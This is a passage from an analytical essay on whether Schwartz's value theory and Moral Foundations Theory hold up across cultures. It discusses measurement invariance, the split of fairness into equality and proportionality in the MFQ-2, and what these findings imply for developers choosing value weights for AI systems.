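Since the borders on the circle are arbitrary, neighbouring values may mix without counting against the theory. Tradition can mix with conformity, for example, but finding tradition next to stimulation would contradict the theory. The maps are therefore a stricter test of the values' order than of their number, which has changed over the years. *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, an early study by Schwartz and Bilsky, had eight domains, including "maturity" and "restrictive conformity".

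### Where the circle appeared, and where it didn't

In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz (1992) used evidence from 20 countries to study what values people have, whether a list of them could be complete, whether different groups mean the same things by them, and how they relate to one another. He concluded that the meanings were "reasonably equivalent across most groups" and that two basic dimensions organise the conflicts between values.

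By 1994 Schwartz had data from 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries. Schoolteachers made up 41 of the samples and university students 42. Teachers and students are easier to compare across countries than whole populations, but they are also unusually well educated, and Schwartz says the test covers only contemporary literate cultures.

The ten values did not always separate. In Brazil, *Motivational Structure of Human Values* found nine distinct values in the answers of 244 students and eight in those of 154 teachers. The survey also worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, as Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) acknowledge in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*.

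The less abstract portraits were meant to solve this problem. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) gave them to representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The answers from all three groups had a structure similar to the predicted one. Two hundred Israeli students answered both questionnaires, and their two sets of scores agreed well enough to suggest that both measure the same values.

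This supports the idea that the old survey was too abstract for some people. The Ugandan girls are the best evidence for it, because the old survey suited their age group badly. But the direct comparison of the two questionnaires used university students, whom the old survey already suited. A stronger test would give both questionnaires to the same people in a place where the circle had not appeared before.

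Education can't be the whole explanation, either. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured how closely the map for each of their 49 groups matched the average map, using a coefficient where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0.85 is a mismatch. The 57-portrait questionnaire, scored for the ten classic values, averaged 0.953. Ronald Fischer's similar analysis of the old survey, which they cite, averaged only 0.525 across 53 samples, even though all the respondents were teachers.

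The most likely explanation is that people's values do have roughly this structure and that a clumsy questionnaire can hide it. This partly defends the theory, but it also means that any finding that the circle appears in a country depends on the questionnaire used. The 57-portrait version went through several revisions, which is normal and sensible but makes a good fit somewhat less surprising than it would have been on the first attempt.

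### What it takes to compare scores

Two countries can produce the same map even though a score of 4 means different things in each. To find out whether scores are comparable, psychologists test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. The usual model for a single item is

answer = intercept + loading × value + noise

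Here "value" is how much the respondent really cares. The loading is how much the answer rises when the respondent cares one unit more, and the intercept is the expected answer when "value" is zero. Researchers test three increasingly strict levels of invariance.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Whether the same set of values appears |
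| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to other things, such as voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

A portrait of someone who follows family customs could have a loading of 0.8 in two hypothetical countries, North and South, but an intercept of 1.0 in North and 1.8 in South. The intercept might be higher in South because the translation is more flattering or because people there think it rude to disown their family's customs.

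| Country | How much people care about tradition, on average | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3.5 | 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.8 |
| South | 3.0 | 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 4.2 |

South appears more traditional although its people care less about tradition. The metric level holds because caring one unit more about tradition raises the answer by 0.8 in both countries. A researcher could therefore correctly find that tradition predicts churchgoing better in North than in South, yet wrongly conclude that South is more traditional.

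In practice nobody can observe the middle column, so researchers fit a statistical model to all the countries at once. They force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries, and check how much worse the model fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a usual minimum.

### Twenty countries, seven values

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, applied these tests to data from the European Social Survey, which used the 21-portrait version in 2002 and 2003. The representative samples from 19 European countries and Israel totaled 39,596 people. Each value had two portraits, except universalism, which had three.

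The survey could not measure all ten values separately in any country. Some pairs correlated too strongly to be modelled as separate values, so the researchers merged them. That left eight values in countries such as Sweden, Spain and Britain, and only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Of the 61 mergers, 59 joined neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and both exceptions were in Hungary. Random mergers would have joined neighbours only about a quarter of the time. The results are good evidence for the order of the values, but they don't do much to show that a short survey can measure all ten.

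For all 20 countries together, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, but kept security, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism separate. Even then, the model fitted well only after they linked four portraits to additional values that those portraits were not meant to measure.

Other researchers, including Knoppen and Saris (2009) in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, have disputed the mergers. The disagreement is partly about method. When Schwartz mapped the same survey data with multidimensional scaling, each of the ten values had its own region in 15 of the 20 countries. Davidov and colleagues suggest that maps emphasize differences between items, while their own method focuses on what items share and works poorly when a value has only two items. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing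 the Theory of Human Values*, describe the same conflict, in which maps confirm the theory but factor analyses separate the values poorly.

A designer needn't delete an axis because of these mergers, since values that correlate across people can still differ in a particular response. But the mergers do show that the questionnaire's 21 answers are not precise enough to give ten separate scores for one person.

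The seven merged values passed the configural test, with a fit index of 0.914. Forcing the loadings to be equal across countries lowered the index only to 0.905, so Davidov and colleagues accepted metric invariance. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well lowered it to 0.816, and they concluded that researchers should not use these data to compare averages on all seven values across all 20 countries.

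Comparisons between fewer countries can still work. For Denmark and Spain, the researchers let the intercepts of five portraits differ and held the rest equal, and this "partial" scalar invariance allowed them to compare all seven values. On a six-point scale, Spaniards put 0.91 points more weight on security than Danes did, and 0.42 more on power and achievement. Danes put 0.40 more on hedonism, and the two countries didn't differ on stimulation. Belgium and Spain were comparable on only five of the seven values, so a developer has to test each combination of countries and values separately.

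Davidov and colleagues also found that the distances between values vary across countries, which Schwartz's theory allows. This complicates the linked sliders described earlier, because the strength of a link estimated in one country may be wrong in another.

### Forty-nine groups, nineteen values

The largest test so far used the 57-portrait questionnaire, which has three portraits for each of the nineteen refined values. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, in 32 language versions. On the combined map, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the predicted order.

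Individual groups also fit well, though less consistently. The first dimension, which separates social from personal concerns, matched the average in all 49 groups. The second, which separates growth from self-protection, matched in 40 and clearly failed to match in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. This second dimension fit better in more developed countries.

Development also mattered for the self-enhancement values (achievement, dominance and control of resources). Without adjustments, the model that treated these three as separate values met all three of the researchers' standards in only 22 of the 49 groups, and the fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that where life is precarious, people have more need to pursue their own interests, and fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less. The portraits may also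 suit richer countries better, and the fit statistics can't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, separate sliders for these three values may make less sense to a user in Accra than to one in Zurich.

Some of the nineteen values are hard to measure reliably in many groups. The researchers calculated how well the three portraits for each value agreed with one another and treated 0.60 as the minimum. Fifteen values reached it in at least 41 groups, but achievement reached it in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility may be inherently hard to measure reliably because it lies between two broader groups of values. They add that it can still predict attitudes and behaviour. However, a system that sets one user's humility weight from three answers would rely on a very noisy estimate.

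For the invariance tests, they split the values into four blocks. This table gives the comparative fit index for each.

| Block of values | Same structure | Same loadings as well | Same intercepts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement, after adjustments | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

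Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed a drop in fit of about 0.01 from one level of invariance to the next. Three blocks met this limit for the loadings, with openness to change right at it. Self-enhancement did not, but it came fairly close on their other measures. No block came close for the intercepts, where the drops ranged from 0.07 to 0.12. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this, because scalar invariance is rare with so many groups. They declined to publish norms for each country because these "would be misleading".

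Results are better among similar countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe an earlier study that used a trial version of the questionnaire in eight Westernised countries and found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values across most of them. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* illustrates a less strict test, which allows small differences between countries where the standard test requires exact equality. Schwartz and Cieciuch think such methods might establish comparability in their data, but they did not try them.

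More recent work mostly strengthens the evidence for the lower levels. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-portrait questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and report that it measured all nineteen values consistently. This sample is valuable because the 49-group study had only 1,201 respondents from mainland China, with an average age of 24. But research within China can't establish that a score of 5 means the same there as in Poland. A recent scoping review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's instruments and judged that the portrait questionnaires performed best. Much of its evidence concerns whether the items for a value are consistent with one another, which doesn't show whether countries' averages are comparable.

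### Shared labels, local meanings

People in very different places seem to organise their values in a similar way. A developer who offers "security" and "stimulation" as reward axes in both Brazil and Japan therefore has decent evidence that people in both countries will recognise them as distinct, conflicting concerns.

How much more the evidence shows depends on how one interprets metric invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch take it as evidence that a value means the same in every group. Davidov and colleagues more cautiously call it a necessary condition for equivalent meaning, and recommend also interviewing people about how they understand the questions.

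Their caution is right, especially for anyone who needs to score behaviour. One portrait in the European survey describes a person who tries to follow the customs "handed down by his religion or his family". A Catholic in Poland and a Jew in Israel can both say that this person is very much like them, and the item can have the same loading in both countries, even though their customs differ. The questionnaire works across cultures because each respondent has his own customs in mind, but a scorer has to decide which customs count. Questionnaires can therefore justify using the same label in two places without justifying the same criteria for which behaviour fits it.

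### Turning survey averages into weights

Yao and colleagues propose representing a country's outlook as weights on ten dimensions. These weights could be set from country averages in published survey data, but any problem with the intercepts would also affect the weights.

Suppose people in the imaginary country of South care more about stimulation (3.5) than about tradition (3.0). If the stimulation item has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.8, its average answer is 3.8, against 4.2 for tradition. A developer who makes the weights proportional to these answers, with a sum of one, gets 0.525 for tradition and 0.475 for stimulation, so the system would favour tradition. Weights proportional to how much people care about each value would be 0.46 for tradition and 0.54 for stimulation.

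Researchers often correct for people who give high answers to everything by subtracting each respondent's average from all of that person's scores. The correction works when the habit affects every value equally. In South it affects only tradition, so tradition still ranks first after the subtraction. Schwartz and Cieciuch write that metric invariance is enough to compare how cultures rank their values. That seems true only if the intercepts differ by about the same amount for every value, which metric invariance does not guarantee.

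Even full scalar invariance would not be enough to produce weights. In the European survey, two portraits that measure power received different average ratings. The portrait of someone who wants to be rich averaged 4.1 and the portrait of someone who wants respect and obedience averaged 3.2, on a scale from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). How important power looks beside tradition therefore depends a good deal on which portraits the psychologists wrote. If the intercepts were the same everywhere, this distortion would be the same in every country, so one could fairly compare power in Spain with power in Denmark. But one still couldn't say that Spaniards would give up two units of power for one of tradition, and the weights in a linear sum specify trade-offs of this kind.

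Another difficulty is that countries largely agree on which values matter most. Across the 49 groups, caring and dependability had the highest typical scores, and dominance and control of resources the lowest. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reported a similar pattern from the older survey. Schwartz and Bardi recommend comparing a country's priorities with this common baseline, because the departures from it are more informative. A developer who copies raw averages will give most countries similar weights. Using the departures instead will make the weights more distinctive, but comparing countries in this way requires scalar invariance.

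The survey data are still useful. Where researchers have established partial scalar invariance, as between Denmark and Spain, a gap of 0.91 on security is probably real, and a developer could reasonably start Spanish users with a somewhat higher security weight. Users could then change that weight, which would be a weak predictor of any particular Spaniard's values.

### People the surveys missed

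Schwartz and Cieciuch's samples came from every inhabited continent, but the only African countries were Ghana and South Africa, both surveyed in English, and the only South Asian country was India. Most of the 49 groups were convenience samples, made up of whoever researchers could reach, and 19 had an average age under 25. The 400 Ghanaian respondents had an average age of 23 and the 343 Turkish respondents 22, while the American average was 44. A difference between Turkish and American average scores could therefore come from age as easily as from nationality.

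The European survey has much better samples, but it covers a narrow range of countries and left out people living in institutions. The 2001 study shows that researchers can reach adolescents in Uganda when they try. The data still include few old people with little schooling, speakers of minority languages or people who can't read, so the evidence is weakest for some of the communities that a universal list might serve worst.

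National samples can also hide differences within a country. Davidov and colleagues point out that researchers have to test for equivalence between ethnic groups in one country as well as between countries. A developer who wants axes for a Roma community in Hungary or a Hmong community in the United States can't rely on a national result.

### Values for oneself and values for a machine

You can't tell from people's answers about themselves how they want a machine to behave. Someone who loves risk may want a very cautious assistant to handle her savings, and a person who cares little about being humble himself might appreciate humility in a chatbot that often makes mistakes.

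Power is the most awkward value to turn into a reward, because a high score on the questionnaire doesn't show which behavior a person wants from the system. If a developer turns the score into a positive weight on dominance, the system could act dominant towards the person, help him dominate other people or show him more stories about powerful men. Someone who wants others to obey him is unlikely to want software that tries to control him.

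## Questionnaire evidence: do the moral foundations hold across cultures?

The moral foundations have been tested for less time than Schwartz's values, and with less success. Most of the tests used one instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The theory's developers replaced it in 2023, after other researchers had struggled to find the five foundations in people's answers.

### The first questionnaire and who answered it

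Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) presented the original 30-item questionnaire in *Mapping the Moral Domain*. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For fairness, one consideration is whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second half, people rate how much they agree with moral statements, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed", which counts towards purity (also called sanctity).

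The survey covered 35,000 people, according to USC Dornsife, the college where Jesse Graham was then teaching. They came through YourMorals.org, a website where visitors fill in questionnaires and learn their scores. All of them answered in English, about 80 per cent lived in the United States, and most were well educated. About 5 per cent in total came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. People who seek out a website to explore their own morals have probably thought about them more than most people have.

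In factor analysis, a factor is a group of items whose answers rise and fall together, so the theory predicts one factor for each foundation. A five-factor model fitted the website data better than models with one or two factors. Respondents from Asia cared slightly more about loyalty and purity than Western respondents.

This study sampled visitors to an English-language website, most of them American, so it shows little about how people in Kenya or Peru organise their moral concerns. Zangari and colleagues, whose survey introduces the theory to people who build language models, describe the study as robust evidence that the five factors emerge consistently across diverse cultures, but the sample can't support that claim.

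### Trouble with the five factors

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews other researchers' studies using the questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Studies in several countries again found that a five-factor model fitted better than models with fewer factors, but its fit was well below the usual standards. The care and fairness scales also had low internal consistency. For instance, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reports reliabilities in Poland of 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness, below the common minimum of 0.70.

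Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues found that parts of the theory did not replicate well among Black Americans, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Their first sample was 58 per cent Black and 42 per cent White. The loadings were equivalent in the two groups but the intercepts were not, so average scores were not comparable. Political conservatism was also less strongly related to authority and purity among Black respondents. A second sample of 490 people gave the same results. A developer who inferred a Black user's weights from the familiar American link between purity and conservatism would therefore often be wrong.

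In a much broader test, researchers gave a 20-item version of the questionnaire to students in 27 countries, with between 139 and 411 respondents in each. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and check the revision on another. In all nine countries of the first set, the five-factor model produced at least one correlation above 1 between two foundations. Such a correlation is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers can support. When the researchers regrouped the items based on the data, only 10 of the 20 were most closely tied to the foundation they were written for.

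The repaired model ran in six of the next nine countries. Across those six, its comparative fit index was 0.870 when only the structure had to be the same, 0.819 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.621 when the intercepts did too. The seven merged Schwartz values in the European Social Survey had fit better at all three levels. In the last nine countries, the repaired model ran only in Brazil and Singapore.

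The researchers listed several possible reasons for the questionnaire's poor performance, including that they had used the short version and had given everyone the items in the same order, which can inflate the correlations between neighbouring items. But two other questionnaires worked better with the same respondents, so the sample was probably not the main problem. An international team developed one of those two from the start, whereas American researchers wrote the moral foundations items, which others then translated.

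The most favourable result comes from Doğruyol and colleagues (2019). In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, they used the same short version in 30 societies and concluded that the five factors hold in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures.

### Why similar tests reach different verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams using different criteria for success. Doğruyol and colleagues were looking for the same five-factor structure in both kinds of society, and they acknowledge that the loadings differ between the two. A shared structure with different loadings is only configural invariance, the lowest level, which doesn't make scores comparable between cultures.

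They also compared two large blocks of societies, while the 27-country team fitted its model to each country separately. Pooling countries makes a model easier to estimate because it has more data, but it can hide differences within each block. Atari and colleagues object to dividing societies at a single cut-off because societies are WEIRD to different degrees.

Another reason is that a model can fit better than its rivals and still fit badly. Graham, Nosek and colleagues compared models with each other, and the five-factor model fitted best. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) found that none of the earlier models fitted well in absolute terms.

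Some researchers give little weight to low values of the fit index for this questionnaire. The index measures how much better a model fits than one in which no items correlate. If the items correlate only weakly, there is little room for improvement, and the index can be low even when the model's errors are small. This objection to the index is reasonable, but it doesn't explain correlations above 1.

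The choice of items matters too. Jonathan Haidt writes on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that 20 items is the shortest version he and his colleagues are willing to endorse. Both large international tests used that version. With only four items per foundation, one awkward translation can badly distort a foundation's score. Atari and colleagues note that an item about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural" was hard to translate for an earlier study in Iran. In that study, the questionnaire failed at every level of invariance between Iran and the United States.

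Even the number of foundations depends on how researchers sort the items. Zakharin and Bates found seven across five studies with 11,496 respondents in total. They kept care and fairness, split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, separated purity from sanctity, and narrowed authority to hierarchy. The theory's own team soon split fairness instead. The results are compatible because factor analysis can only separate concerns that the questionnaire asks about.

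### Splitting fairness in two

Critics had complained for years that the theory neglected equality. Others had found that a belief in proportional rewards was distinct from all five foundations, including fairness. Atari and colleagues accepted both criticisms and replaced fairness with equality, which concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. They stress that the two are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person can want hard workers to earn more and also want less inequality.

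They then wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, and cut it down in stages.

| Where they tested it | Respondents | Items tested | Items kept for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, India | 840 | 116 | 90 |
| United States, India, Iran | 971 | 90 | 71 |
| United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | 71 | 50, including one new item |
| 19 other countries, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya and Peru | 3,902 | 50 | 36 (final version) |

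The new version drops the ratings of relevance, which had made the old scores less consistent and confused some researchers. Instead, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them or their opinions. The team included Iran early because the old questionnaire had done badly there. Economic sanctions prevented them from paying Iranians, and they stopped at 100 respondents. In the last stage they recruited about 205 people per country from survey panels, aiming for a realistic mix of ages, genders and political views.

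The six factors fitted the combined data from the 19 countries very well, with a fit index of 0.979. A test that treated the countries as separate groups gave 0.896. Atari and colleagues call 0.896 a good fit, although it is slightly below the usual minimum of 0.90 and further below the 0.95 that some critics of the first questionnaire wanted.

To check whether country averages are comparable, the researchers used alignment, a method that looks for a solution in which most items behave nearly alike across countries and a few differ a lot. By a common rule of thumb, averages are comparable if no more than 25 per cent of the loadings or intercepts differ. The loadings hardly differed for any foundation, but the intercepts varied more.

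| Foundation | Share of intercepts that differed between countries |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Purity fails the test, so its country averages are the least comparable of the six. It is also the foundation on which countries seem to differ most, since its scores rose most steeply with a country's cultural distance from the United States. The evidence for the other five is better than Schwartz and Cieciuch's evidence for the nineteen refined values, but partly because alignment is a more lenient method. Schwartz's data might also look better under alignment.

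The foundations' names are broader than the items used to measure them, which matters to anyone turning the foundations into axes. All six equality items are about how to divide money, rewards or resources, and none is about whether courts should treat rich and poor alike. The two items most closely tied to purity are about chastity and virginity before marriage. An item about treating the body like a temple was more closely tied to authority than to purity. A developer who used this research to justify a broad "purity" axis covering diet, prayer and dress would be going well beyond what it measured.

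### Are equality and proportionality really separate?

Equality and proportionality appear to be separate concerns, because people's scores on them correlated only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.21 across the 19 countries. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium, where it was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Atari and colleagues suggest that the two are more independent in WEIRD societies, but the uncertainty around that trend is nearly as large as the trend.

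A sample of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, completed the new questionnaire along with other psychological scales. Equality correlated 0.56 with support for redistributing wealth, and proportionality correlated −0.10, as one would expect if the scales are valid. Support for rewarding merit gave a less clear result, correlating 0.50 with proportionality but also 0.42 with equality. Perhaps many people favour both equality and rewarding merit, or some respondents agreed with whatever they read.

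The old fairness score correlated 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality, so it mixed the two and leaned towards equality. One of its items was the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. The new questionnaire also predicts other attitudes better, explaining on average 37 per cent of the variation in 30 outcomes, compared with 30 per cent for the old one. Its advantage remained significant when the researchers left proportionality out.

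### How the foundations relate to one another

Researchers have often sorted the foundations into an "individualizing" group (care and fairness) and a "binding" group (loyalty, authority and purity). Atari and colleagues tested this grouping by drawing a network of the foundations for each country. They joined two foundations with a line if their scores were still related after controlling for all the others, then used an algorithm to find clusters.

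In 262,629 American responses to the old questionnaire, the two groups were almost completely separate. With the new questionnaire, 16 of the 19 countries had only one cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had two, with care and equality in one and everything else in the other. Peru also had two, but equality was grouped with purity.

Replacing a tool's five or six sliders with two, one for individualizing concerns and one for binding concerns, might suit many users in New Zealand. In Egypt, the foundations form a single cluster, so two sliders would impose a division that doesn't appear in people's answers. With about 205 respondents per country, another sample might well change a particular country's clusters, but the overall pattern suggests that the two groups are not universal.

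In the networks, the foundation most strongly connected to the rest was authority in 14 countries, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. A strong connection means that someone's score on that foundation is a good guide to their other scores, not that people consider the foundation important. These connections could help a designer choose starting weights for a user who has set only one slider.

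### Tests by other researchers

The MFQ-2's developers chose its items using some of the data on which they then reported its fit, so independent tests are valuable. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, re-analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. The six-factor model fitted well, with a fit index of 0.980. However, a model with one general factor scored 0.956, which also passes the strict standard of 0.95, and it narrowly missed the standard on another measure. The six factors describe these answers better, but a reader who saw only the 0.980 would overestimate how distinct they are.

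The individualizing and binding groups of foundations correlated at 0.97 in Ghana, so they were nearly indistinguishable. Wild and colleagues suggest that Ghanaian culture may blur the distinction. In the ethics of the Akan, the country's largest ethnic group and about half of the sample, a person becomes a person through other people, so protecting individuals and belonging to a community are hard to separate. Purity was again the least reliable scale, at 0.58. The respondents were students with an average age of 24 who answered in English, so they do not represent Ghana as a whole.

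Wild and colleagues also cite support for the six foundations from Doğruyol and colleagues (2024) in Turkey and from Zakharin and Bates (2023) in American and British data. However, Zakharin and Bates again found that loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation were separate. The split in fairness has therefore held up reasonably well so far, and loyalty may be the next foundation to be split.

### What a single fairness score hides

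The split directly affects systems with adjustable weights. Suppose Ana worked 30 hours on a job and Ben worked 10, and they ask an assistant how to divide the 1,000 dollars they earned. The assistant could suggest 500 dollars each, or 750 for Ana and 250 for Ben. Both answers are recognisably fair, so a scorer with a single fairness axis might reasonably give each of them 0.8.

| Recommendation | Care | Fairness (one axis) | Equality | Proportionality |
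|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars each | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 750 for Ana, 250 for Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Two communities can both put fairness first, yet one may think that partners should share equally and the other that pay should follow work. If the only axes are care and fairness, the answers favoring each view both get 0.6 times the weight on care plus 0.8 times the weight on fairness, so they tie whatever the weights are. A non-linear formula wouldn't separate them either, because their scores on both axes are identical.

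Something else then has to break the tie. If the equal split sounds slightly kinder and gets 0.65 for care, it wins in both communities at any positive weight on care. People in the second community may raise the weight on fairness, but that only narrows the gap. If the tool learns weights from choices instead, the second community's consistent preference for 750 and 250 will look like noise or indifference to care.

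With separate axes for equality and proportionality, the first community can set weights of 0.2 for care, 0.6 for equality and 0.2 for proportionality:

Equal split = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72

Split by hours = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48

The second community swaps the last two weights and gets the opposite result. A single slider from "equal" to "proportional" would also separate these communities, but it would misrepresent people who care a lot about both or about neither.

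If a fairness scorer leans towards equality, as the old questionnaire did, raising the weight on fairness is worse than a tie for the second community, because it moves outputs further from what that community considers fair. Models trained on the older five foundations have only this one axis to represent the whole dispute.

Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality settles one disagreement but not others. Suppose Ben has three children and Ana has none, and a third community thinks Ben should get more because he needs more. That answer could score poorly on both axes. One could add an axis for need, and perhaps another for seniority, but the questionnaires contain no rule for when to stop.

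### Morality as cooperation

A rival theory does offer a rule for choosing which values to include. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues argue that morality is a set of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation that game theory describes, so a list of moral values should contain one entry for each kind of cooperation. Their list has seven: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property.

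Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched anthropologists' written records of 60 societies for passages about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where a passage revealed a moral judgement.

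Written records avoid many problems with questionnaires. Nobody has to read a translated item or use a five-point scale, and the sample includes small societies that online panels never reach. But the researchers searched only for cooperative behaviour, so they could not have found a moral concern unrelated to cooperation. Near-unanimous approval also doesn't help a developer set weights, since people who all consider bravery and fairness good may still disagree about which matters more.

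Curry objects that no underlying theory determines what belongs on the list of moral foundations. He thinks this is why the list doesn't include family, bravery or property as separate foundations, and why it does include purity, which doesn't correspond to any particular kind of cooperation.

Atari and colleagues reply that leaving out purity is a mistake, because it is an important concern in less WEIRD societies. They also say that their own list was always open to revision. An earlier paper on the theory said there may be "74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only five" foundations, and the 2011 paper predicted that one of the foundations might turn out to be two.

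A new foundation must meet five criteria, which Graham and colleagues set out in 2013. People must commonly apply the concern when judging others, react to violations with immediate feeling, and share it across many cultures. There must also be evidence that humans are innately prepared for it and a good evolutionary explanation of why. Liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency are among the candidates, but Atari and colleagues had no cross-culturally valid measures of them, so their absence from the questionnaire is not evidence that people care less about them.

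This reply deals well with the charge that the list is incomplete. It is less convincing on the charge that the list lacks a principle, because the criteria can screen candidates but can't generate them. Curry's theory can generate them, but only if morality is all about cooperation. Yet people also condemn some disgusting but harmless acts, which seems to contradict this. His list also has just one entry for dividing resources fairly, so a developer who adopted it would still have to deal with Ana and Ben.

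The choice between the two theories matters for someone who wants advice that honours obligations to ageing parents. Curry's list has an entry for family, but the MFQ-2 counts its item about obedience to parents towards authority, so giving authority more weight would also favour strong leaders and respect for tradition.

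## Evidence from language and local moralities: which values do the lists leave out?

Respondents can't report a value that a questionnaire doesn't ask about. Factor analysis can't reveal the omission, because it uses only how the answers to the listed items vary together. If Schwartz and his colleagues had left the three humility portraits out of their 57-portrait questionnaire, the other eighteen values could have fitted just as well, and the results would not have shown that humility was missing.

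Schwartz let researchers in 18 countries add items to his survey, but they already knew his list, which may have shaped what they thought was missing. A stronger check starts from a dictionary, people's own words, a list written outside the West, or the conduct that people call immoral.

### Starting from the dictionary

Lexical studies assume, as *From Affect to Values* puts it, that the more significant a characteristic is, the more likely people are to express it in language. They work in four steps:

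1. Researchers collect every word in a dictionary or word database that might name a value.
2. Judges remove words that don't name values, along with near-synonyms.
3. Respondents rate how much each remaining value guides their lives.
4. Principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, sorts the words into groups.

Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik were the first to apply this method to values, using Estonian words, in 2002. Walter Renner followed in 2003 with German words and Austrian respondents, and Boele de Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven in 2008 with Dutch. Researchers in Spain later did the same for Spanish.

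| Language | Words rated | Respondents | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 78, chosen from 560 | 294 | Benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism, self-realization |
| German | 383 nouns and 299 adjectives | 456 | Intellectualism, balance, conservatism, salvation, profit |
| Dutch | 641, plus 25 from Schwartz's survey | 634 | Eight, including benevolence, love and happiness, competence, organization and achievement, status and comfort, and spirituality |
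| Spanish | 566 | 532 | Social recognition, competence, love and happiness, benevolence, idealism, equilibrium, family |

Benevolence appears in three of the four languages, and the Estonian hedonism, conservatism and self-enhancement factors have obvious counterparts in Schwartz's theory. Other factors are harder to place. "Love and happiness" appears in both Dutch and Spanish but matches none of the ten values. Spanish also had separate factors for family and for equilibrium. Other studies have not clearly reproduced the Estonian broadmindedness factor.

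Religious concerns formed a factor in two of the languages, salvation in German and spirituality in Dutch. Schwartz had considered spirituality as an eleventh value but left it out because its meaning was not consistent across cultures. That rule is sensible for a theory of universal values, but a developer who adopts the resulting list also leaves out values that matter a lot in some places and mean something different, or nothing much, in others.

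Aavik and Allik also gave their respondents Schwartz's survey, and the scores often didn't match even where the Estonian themes and Schwartz's values had the same names. The correlations were moderate, each Estonian theme was related to several of Schwartz's values, and his survey barely predicted some of the Estonian factors. At the broadest level, though, they found the same two dimensions as Schwartz. Other researchers looked for values in people's autobiographical stories and found a detailed structure that differed from Schwartz's, but still saw a broad division between personal and social values. So the two main dimensions of the value circle seem to be more consistent across methods than the ten or nineteen values are.

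### What dictionaries miss

Lexical studies still depend on researchers' choices. The Spanish team began with a database of 31,428 common words, all three to twelve letters long, on the theory that longer words are mostly scholarly. That rule excludes *responsabilidad* (fifteen letters) and *independencia* (thirteen), which any Spanish speaker knows. The adjective *responsable* is short enough to pass, so the list may still have included the idea of responsibility. One researcher then cut the list to 2,356 words before anyone else judged them. The raters of the final 566 words were all students, with an average age of 22, and about four fifths were women.

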